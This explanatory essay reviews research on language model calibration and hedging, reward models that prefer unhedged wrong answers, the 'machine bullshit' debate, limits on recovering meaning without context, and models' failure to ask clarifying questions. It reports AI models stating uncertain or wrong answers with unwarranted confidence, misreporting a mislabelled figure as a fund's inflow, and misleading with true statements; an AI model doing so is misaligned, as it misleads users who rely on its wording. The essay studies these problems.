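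The explanation also predicts where calibration should fail. In a long calculation, a model cannot predict its final answer in advance, and base models became miscalibrated when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. They were underconfident, because the most common final answer to the easier problems was nearly always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the samples. In another test, researchers gave Qwen2.5 models of five sizes a small add-on, which they trained to predict the model's spread of answers from the question alone. The model tended to be well calibrated where this prediction was easy. The test needs no answer key, because it compares a model's predictions only with its own replies.

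The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues also requires the questions to resemble the training text, so poor calibration on open questions from TruthfulQA would be consistent with it. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on the same test, but they used questions with lettered options.

These findings are some evidence that prediction teaches more than word sequences. "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin differently, but the model's probabilities are accurate for the answer they share. However, the theorem holds for any way of grouping replies, even by their last letter, and the researchers chose to group them by meaning. This grouping also ignores hedges, counting "Paris, I'm certain" and "possibly Paris" as the same answer, so a model can pass the test however certain it sounds.

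### How post-training affects the probabilities

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version that had also learned to imitate sample responses, and a version with preference optimisation on top. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, because imitation uses the same penalty as pretraining and preference optimisation does not. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning harmed calibration significantly and that reinforcement learning afterwards did little further harm. The data may explain the difference. Synthetic instructions with an unsuitable distribution did the most harm in the 2023 study, and Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training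 text.

Some of the calibration lost in training with human feedback is easy to restore. Kadavath and colleagues raised the "temperature" of a model trained this way to 2.5, which flattens its probabilities. Two options with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 would move to 0.71 and 0.29. This largely restored calibration on three tests, so training had exaggerated the model's preferences without destroying the information in them. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do harm that a temperature change cannot repair.

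Post-trained models also seem more sensitive to how a question or answer is presented. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 changed its answers more than the base version did when researchers reworded the question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in the chat format, so the format might be the cause. It is probably part of the cause, since *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

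*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) concludes that developers don't need to invent calibration and "just need to stop destroying it". Preserving calibration would be worthwhile because software could use the probabilities to decide when to search or ask for help, but it would not fix the wording. Even with perfect calibration, the model in the Vanuatu example would state falsehoods without hedging.

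### Why the wording does not follow

Suppose that 40 of 100 documents state that Luganville is the capital of Vanuatu and 60 state that it is Port Vila, all without hedging. The best predictor assigns the two answers probabilities of 40% and 60%, and it never hedges because none of the documents does. The uncertainty comes from disagreement between authors who were each sure. People also seldom publish that they don't know a fact, so a model has few examples of admitted ignorance to imitate.

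Text contains plenty of hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) cites a large linguistic literature on epistemic markers and divides the markers into weakeners such as "maybe" and strengtheners such as "I'm certain". But authors hedge when they themselves are unsure, so a good predictor will hedge about the causes of a war, as historians do, even if it has learned everything they wrote. It will also name capitals without hedging, as an atlas does, even if it has learned that page badly. A model could learn exactly what "might" means without learning anything from prediction about using it to mark gaps in its own knowledge.

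A sentence without markers of uncertainty still expresses certainty. Hearers expect speakers to follow Grice's maxim of Quality, so they assume that someone who makes a plain statement believes it and has evidence for it. This is why "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd, as the philosopher G. E. Moore observed, even though both halves could be true. Timothy Williamson proposed the stricter norm that people should assert only what they know. Under this norm, it would be wrong to tell a friend "Your lottery ticket lost" before the draw is announced, even if the odds against the ticket were a million to one. By either standard, a speaker who is 40% confident that the capital is Luganville should not state it flatly, but could say "Luganville, possibly".

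Readers apply this convention to machines. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI's answers to difficult questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and nearly as often when it was a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed uncertainty, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. In a separate 50-round game with feedback, five confidently worded mistakes among the first 20 answers lowered people's scores, and the scores stayed lower after the wording became reliable.

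Models also mostly produced plain statements. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, and only 5% of their answers contained any epistemic marker when the prompt didn't ask for one. When prompts asked for markers, written reasoning or both, 20% of answers contained markers of certainty and 14% contained markers of uncertainty. Answers with markers of certainty were right 53% of the time and those with markers of uncertainty 32%, while guessing would score 25%. The markers therefore carried some information, but answers that expressed certainty were wrong nearly half the time.

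### Rewards for sounding sure

Preference training seems to have made this worse. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), raters were less likely to find errors in more assertive responses. That alone doesn't prove that assertiveness biased them, since better responses may also sound more assertive. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong response over an accurate, hedged one, and that models learn to produce what looks like knowledge.

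Tests of reward models, the programs that score responses during this training, isolate the effect better. According to *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models prefer a response with a high confidence score attached, whether it is one that people had chosen or one they had rejected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer and changing nothing else. An ideal reward model would rank the possibilities in this order, from best to worst:

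1. a right answer, stated directly
2. a right answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer, stated directly

All five reward models significantly preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it, which reverses the last two places in the ranking. When only the right answer had a hedge, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. An assistant trained on such rewards scores higher by dropping the hedge, whether or not its answer is right.

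Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Base models tended to use weakeners such as "I think", while models trained on human feedback tended to use strengtheners such as "I'm certain". It therefore seems that prediction accounts for the unhedged statements, while preference training adds claims of certainty and discourages hedges that a user might have needed.

### Hedges, abstentions and scores in 2026

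Models also express too much certainty when the prompt contains all the information they need. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave 450 short stories to Qwen3-4B. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model has to answer whether it is in the blue box. The pencil might be there, and it must be if the story also rules out the red box.

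The model consistently and correctly expressed certainty when the story settled the question. When the story did not, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases if it had to complete a sentence (with words such as "is" or "might be"), in 27% if it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% if it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The rating question may explain part of the 80%, because the model had to give a score without first giving an answer, and a 5 could mean that it was sure the story left the matter open.

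The researchers then looked for internal features (recurring patterns of activation) that pushed the model towards "might" and "could". Strengthening the 20 most influential ones corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences. It also turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", but moved only one of 241 confidence scores below 5. Suppressing these features removed all expressions of uncertainty from cases the model had got right, while suppressing the features for certainty changed nothing. So this model makes flat statements by default and writes "might" only when a small set of features overrides that default. The study tested one small model with its written reasoning turned off.

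A model could in principle use hedges consistently but give them its own meanings. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure, people would misread the word, but it would still be a reliable sign of the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this kind of consistency. They asked each model to hedge when uncertain, then measured its confidence in a sentence as the share of further replies to the same question that did not contradict it. They defined a marker's value as the model's average confidence in the sentences containing it, and treated sentences with no marker as a separate category.

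| Model | Typical error of a marker's value, same task | Typical error, different task | Spread between markers | Agreement on ranking | The same without unmarked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

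The spread is the standard deviation of the markers' values divided by their average. If the average were 0.8, a spread of 0.2 would mean that markers typically differed from the average by only 0.16. Across the 13 models, the spread ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, although the models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. The markers' values also shifted between tasks, so a reader who learned what a model's markers meant in trivia answers would misread them in medical answers.

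The last two columns show how closely the order of the markers agreed across datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement. For most models, this agreement depended largely on unmarked sentences. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but little from whether it chose "perhaps" or "probably". Larger models used their markers more consistently across tasks but did not distinguish them any better.

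Liu and Cohan measure a model's confidence by the consistency of its replies, not their accuracy. A model that always gives the same wrong capital for a country counts as fully confident. Hedging that answer would help the user but would count against the marker's reliability.

### Training the words to match

A reward can favour accurate wording if it scores the stated confidence along with the answer. One long-established rule sets a penalty of (s − y)², where s is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer that is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 0.60 for stating certainty and 0.24, the lowest possible, for stating 0.4. Ordinary accuracy scoring gives both the same score. The rule only works if confidence is stated as a number, though, and the 2026 results suggest that models express uncertainty poorly in numbers.

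*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* adjusts the rewards to remove the preference for high confidence scores, and reports that stated confidence became better calibrated with little loss of performance. Fein and colleagues instead corrected the reward models themselves, by averaging a model's activations separately for hedged and direct answers and removing the direction that separated the two averages. The corrected models preferred the direct version of an answer when they had ranked the right answer first, and the hedged version when they had ranked a wrong answer first. They must therefore have encoded some information about their own reliability, which the bias against hedging had masked.

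Better-calibrated probabilities do not automatically make a model's wording reflect its uncertainty. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a model's confidence in its token predictions to reward it. This improved the calibration of the model's probabilities on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without harming accuracy, but the paper did not test hedging.

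Prompts have mixed effects too. Telling a model that it has good access to its own uncertainty brings its wording, as people interpret it, closer to its confidence. But when Liu and Cohan tried such a prompt on four models, the spread between markers fell in all of them, from 0.29 to 0.13 for the smaller Llama. Apparently, a model's overall level of caution can become more appropriate while its individual hedges become harder to tell apart.

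### Whether models produce bullshit

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that "bullshit" describes the output of language models better than "hallucination" does. "Hallucination" suggests that a system normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it, while a model produces true and false sentences in the same way. They call speech without concern for truth "soft" bullshit, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and the hard kind if it has intentions.

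The training objective doesn't depend on whether text is true. But a network can be sensitive to something outside its objective, and base models' probabilities do correlate with whether their answers are right. Defenders of the thesis that models produce bullshit can reply that a model may track the truth without caring about it, as a barometer tracks the weather. That reply saves the thesis but makes it less interesting, because no instrument cares about anything, and people don't call a barometer's readings bullshit.

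In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference by what a model does. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between how probable the model takes a claim to be and whether it makes the claim. An honest speaker, whose claims follow its beliefs, scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs, and this respects Frankfurt's distinction. A speaker whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. The researchers report that training on human feedback significantly increased bullshit. They also classify it into four kinds: empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

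The index uses a model's probabilities to measure its beliefs. Post-training often distorts these probabilities, so a higher score could partly mean that they had become a worse record of what the model encodes. The index also doesn't measure how confidently a model states its claims. A model that flatly states every claim to which it assigns a probability above 50% would score well, even though many of its statements would lack adequate evidence. Training a model to hedge everything wouldn't solve the problem, because vague qualifications count as weasel words, which are also a kind of bullshit.

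The thesis fits the wording of answers better than their content. A careful speaker sounds less sure when the evidence is weaker, but the studies of epistemic markers found only a loose connection between how sure models sound and how strong their evidence is. *The Polite Liar* traces this to rewards for sounding knowledgeable, an explanation close to Frankfurt's idea of speaking for effect. On that account, developers could reduce the bullshit by changing the rewards, even if models never come to care about truth.

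Grice's maxim and Williamson's norm apply to speakers who assert things, and models may not assert anything. An actor who says "The king is dead" on stage asserts nothing, so he breaks no norm if the line is false. For Brandom, asserting something means taking responsibility for it, and it is not obvious that a model can do that. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a model's outputs are meaningless strings, so they cannot be assertions. If models do not assert, a flat falsehood from one is not improper in the way that a person's would be. It is more like a misprint in a railway timetable, which misleads passengers without expressing anyone's belief.

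A railway company, however, is responsible for its timetable, and passengers can reasonably treat the printed times as the company's claims. Developers of assistants usually do not take responsibility for individual answers, and they warn users that the system can make mistakes. The warning applies equally to answers with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, so it does not help a reader decide which to check.

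## What words leave out when context is missing, results of 2026

An assistant can also mislead a user with a true answer to a question the user did not mean. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Indian mutual fund with two versions that hold the same investments but charge different fees. Over the same three years, one returned 14.72% a year and the other 13.97%. Someone who asks for "the fund's return" needs one of those figures, but the question doesn't specify which.

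In August 2026, Cheng and Cotterell derived a limit on how often anyone could recover a speaker's intended meaning from words alone (*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*).

### Meaning, context and utterance

In their model, a speaker in a context C intends a meaning M and produces an utterance U. C covers everything except the current utterance, including who is speaking, where they are and what they have already said. It affects both what the speaker wants to convey and how they say it. The listener then infers the meaning from U and C. For simplicity, the model assumes that speaker and listener share a context and that the exchange lasts a single turn.

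Measured in bits, the entropy of two equally likely possibilities is 1 and that of four is 2. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the words, and H(M|U,C) is what remains for someone who also has the context. The difference between them is the information that context adds to the words, written I(M;C|U):

I(M;C|U) = H(M|U) − H(M|U,C)

Moving one term to the other side gives

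H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U).

This holds for any speaker and any language because it only rearranges a definition. Cheng and Cotterell also assume that H(M|U,C) is usually small, since people mostly understand each other. If so, context would remove most of the uncertainty that words leave.

Suppose Ann wants Ben to bring her a red scarf, a blue scarf, a red hat or a blue hat, all equally likely, and she texts him only "my scarf" or "my hat". Ben starts with two bits of uncertainty, and after reading her message he has one bit left, so H(M|U) = 1. If he also knows which colour goes with the coat she is wearing, he has no uncertainty left, so H(M|U,C) = 0. The context therefore adds one bit to the message, which is I(M;C|U) = 1.

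### The ceiling on accuracy

The next step turns uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Let Z be any representation of the utterance, such as a language model's activations. Z comes from U alone, so it cannot contain information about M that U lacks. Suppose a decoder guesses the meaning from Z and is right with probability p. Someone who has the guess and wants the true meaning needs to learn two things:

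1. Whether the guess is right. This takes at most H₂(p) bits on average, where H₂(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).
2. If it is wrong, which of the other meanings is right. With |M| meanings in total, this takes at most log(|M| − 1) bits, and it is necessary only a fraction 1 − p of the time.

Together these must cover all the uncertainty that the words leave, which is Fano's inequality:

H(M|U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) · log(|M| − 1).

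Solving for the p outside H₂ gives the theorem:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1).

Since p appears on both sides, the ceiling is the largest p that satisfies the inequality, which a computer can find numerically.

For Ann's message, H(M|U) is 1 bit and log₂ 3 is 1.585. The ceiling on p is therefore about 0.81, because H₂(0.81) is 0.70 and 0.19 × 1.585 is 0.30, which add up to 1. But Ben has only the words, which leave two equally likely items, so he can be right only 50% of the time. The ceiling is valid but loose, because it depends on the amount of uncertainty and not on how that uncertainty is spread. One bit would also remain if the message made one item 81% likely and each of the other three about 6% likely, and Ben could then be right 81% of the time.

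### Ciphers, pronouns and colours

Cheng and Cotterell first checked the theorem on six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen words. Ten of the words have one fixed meaning each. The other five work like a cipher with the context as the key, so each can have any of the ten meanings, and the word alone gives no information about which one is meant. The languages differ in how often speakers use the cipher words. Small networks trained to infer the meaning from the word alone never exceeded the theorem's ceiling on accuracy. Here too the ceiling can be well above the best achievable accuracy. In the language where 60% of utterances use the fixed words, the ceiling is just over 80%, but the best achievable accuracy is 64%.

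The first test on natural language used Mandarin, in which speakers can drop a pronoun that the situation makes obvious. After dinner with a friend, a woman can ask the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?", and the friend understands "you". The test used 904,996 television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of cases. The task was to identify which of twelve pronouns it was from the subtitle alone.

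The researchers trained probes on the activations of six models for a sample of 50,000 subtitles. Three were language models: Qwen-2.5 (14 billion parameters), Llama-3 (8 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). The other three had also trained on images: Qwen-2.5 VL (7 billion), LLaVA 1.5 (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). A simple baseline copied the pronoun if the subtitle contained one and otherwise predicted "I". It was right 85% of the time, and no model did considerably better. Every model scored below the ceiling, which the paper gives as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

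The 85% is less impressive than it looks, since about 80% of the subtitles contain the answer. On the dropped pronouns, the baseline was right only about a quarter of the time. The ceiling of 0.93 is also doubtful as a limit for the models, because the researchers appear to have calculated it from just thirteen forms (the twelve pronouns, or none) and ignored the rest of the sentence. Other words can help, as in "Love you", where the missing pronoun is probably "I", so the ceiling for whole sentences could be higher. The models trained on images received no footage in this test, so their results don't show how much a picture of the scene would help.

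The other natural-language test came from a game in which a speaker describes one of three colour chips, for example as "Darkish red", and a listener picks it out. The researchers used 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. The models received the description without the chips and had to locate the colour in a three-dimensional space with sides of length 1. A guess within 0.2 of the right colour counted as correct. All six models scored below the calculated ceiling of 0.70.

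That ceiling relies on a second theorem, for continuous meanings, whose proof has a gap. The proof uses reference points at least 0.4 apart, assigns every colour to its nearest point and applies Fano's inequality to the points. It assumes that a guess within 0.2 of the true colour always has the same nearest point as that colour, which is false near the boundary between two points' areas. For example, if meanings lie on a line from 0 to 1, with reference points at 0, 0.5 and 1, a speaker might mean 0.24 or 0.26 with equal probability, and use words that don't reveal which. A guess of 0.25 is always close enough, but the method gives a ceiling of 77%. The colour results are therefore consistent with the general idea, but they don't confirm a proven limit.

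### Reading one sentence and learning a language

Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on text without its context learn "provably impoverished representations of intended meaning". Their first theorem supports a narrower claim, because the limit it establishes comes from what one utterance contains. A fluent speaker of Mandarin who saw only the line "Have chewing gum?" would face the same limit as a language model. A model could have learned exactly how a situation determines a dropped pronoun and still fail to recover the pronoun because it lacks information about the situation. By contrast, the 2021 impossibility proof limits what a learner can work out about a language from assertions. The theorem supports Bender and Koller's view that intents lie partly outside the text, but not their conclusion that a learner given only text cannot learn how text relates to intents.

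The theorem's "context" also includes the earlier conversation, which a deployed model usually receives. Let T be the earlier text and S everything else about the situation. The information that context adds then splits into two parts:

I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;S|U,T).

A model given an isolated subtitle lacks both parts, while a model in the middle of a conversation lacks only the second, which the conversation doesn't supply. If Ann mentioned her red coat ten minutes ago, the second part may be zero. The theorem still applies in a conversation, with U standing for everything the model receives, but the ceiling is higher. The same is true in training, where a predictor normally reads the preceding lines of dialogue first. Cheng and Cotterell did not measure how large the second part is in ordinary use, and they leave limits for systems with added context to later work.

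Assistants that compress old conversations into stored notes can lose what they and the user agreed on. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) investigates whether such agreements survive compression and still guide the assistant in a later session.

### What documents, pictures and questions can restore

Looking up information supplies only some of the missing context. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, on a sample of 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One such question is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on the clear questions and from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous ones. The gain was smaller on the ambiguous questions probably because an encyclopedia can list all three actresses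 but can't show which film the user has in mind.

A picture could sometimes show what the words leave out, such as whom a speaker is facing or what colour Ann's coat is, but not an intention that leaves no visible trace, such as which Annie somebody is thinking of.

The most direct way to get missing context is to ask for it. If Ben replies "Red or blue?", Ann's answer supplies exactly the missing bit. But the answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit, so larger gaps take several well-chosen questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested whether models can choose such questions. They studied underspecified problems, where the question is clear but facts needed to answer it are missing, rather than ambiguous ones, where the words have several readings. In one kind of problem, a model had to decide whether a statement followed from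 a set of rules, and could ask whether a missing fact was true, one fact at a time.

The models mistook these problems for complete ones only 0.6% of the time, but they were much worse at judging how much was missing. When the answer depended on two missing facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked out the right pair of facts more than 40% of the time, or the right three more than 20%, and the models often stopped asking too early. They answered correctly when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so their difficulty was in finding out what they needed rather than in reasoning with it. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

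### Answering as if the context were shared

In practice, many assistants do not ask for clarification at all. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message at each point. They counted three ways people build common ground: asking what the other person meant, asking a follow-up question and acknowledging what they said. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these. In the conversations about emotional support and donations, it never asked for clarification.

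Training on preferences probably contributes to models' disagreement with people about when to clarify, follow up or acknowledge. In a widely used preference dataset, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A 7-billion-parameter model agreed less and less with people about these choices as researchers trained it on such data, whereas earlier training on sample responses had no clear effect. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask questions roughly quadrupled its follow-ups in the support conversations, to about one and a half times the human rate, but their timing still matched people's poorly.

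Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs. People who played the assistant in a comparison set also clarified in 2% of turns, so the AI assistants' rate is not necessarily too low. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the AI assistants, against 3% with the human ones. This is better evidence of a problem, though the kinds of task also differed, which may account for some of the gap.

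The researchers also built a test from requests that seemed likely to need a question in reply, such as a snippet of code with no instructions. Models from 2024 and early 2025 asked the appropriate kind of question 2.2% of the time and refrained 96% of the time when no question was needed. On average they scored 23%, below the 33% expected from random choices. The test relies on a program that predicted how users would continue, and that program was only moderately better than chance, so some of the "missing" questions may have been unnecessary.

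Models may fail to ask for clarification even when they can detect that a question is ambiguous. Most of the models that Su and Cardie tested recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, often 60% to 80% of the time. When simply given the question, they nearly always answered it, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Adding the Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. But several models also called many of the clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent recognition came from a tendency to label questions ambiguous.

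*When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026) found that models' safety training handles openly stated harm better than harm that a request only implies.

### How often the guess is wrong

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leaving a detail out of a question. They wrote 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without the person or thing the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered both versions.

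| Outcome | Complete question | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for the detail or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Of the answers the models gave, 39.1% were wrong for the complete questions and 52.0% for the shortened ones. The share of all questions answered wrongly did not rise, because the models asked for clarification or declined to answer a third of the shortened questions. They did so far more often than in the earlier studies, but "this chief" is obviously missing context, whereas "Who played Annie?" looks complete.

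The comparison is fairest for the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions of a question. In 97 of them, removing the detail turned a right answer into a wrong one, and in 20 it did the reverse. The 52.0% may understate the risk of guessing, because the questions came from public benchmarks and a model could sometimes have recognised the original, and because some shortened versions still contained strong clues.

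The wording of the answers gave users little warning that a detail was missing. Only 5.7% of answers to shortened questions stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers when the detail was missing and 22.3% when it was included, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The financial study found much higher error rates in a setting designed to produce them. Yadav and colleagues asked three models questions about Indian funds, supplied data through a lookup tool, and instructed the models to use any data provided. The models got 7 of 126 answers wrong when the data included every relevant figure, clearly labelled, and 96 of 126 wrong when the tool returned only a vaguely labelled figure that was not the one requested. In one case, the user asked how much new money had flowed into a category of funds, and the tool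 returned a number labelled "growth". GPT-4.1 reported it as the inflow, although it was the change in the funds' total value and almost three times too high.

Newer models varied widely. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 of the 126 cases and usually pointed out the problem or asked about it. Gemini 3.8 Flash and three small open-weight models were each wrong in 99 to 113 cases. These figures show how such errors arise but, as Yadav and colleagues state, not how often ordinary users encounter them.

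These errors are hard to catch because the figure appears in the source, so a program that checks the answer against the source will pass it. In the same study, an AI judge caught mislabelled figures only when the researchers told it what each field in the data meant, and even then it passed answers that rested on a different, unstated reading of the question.
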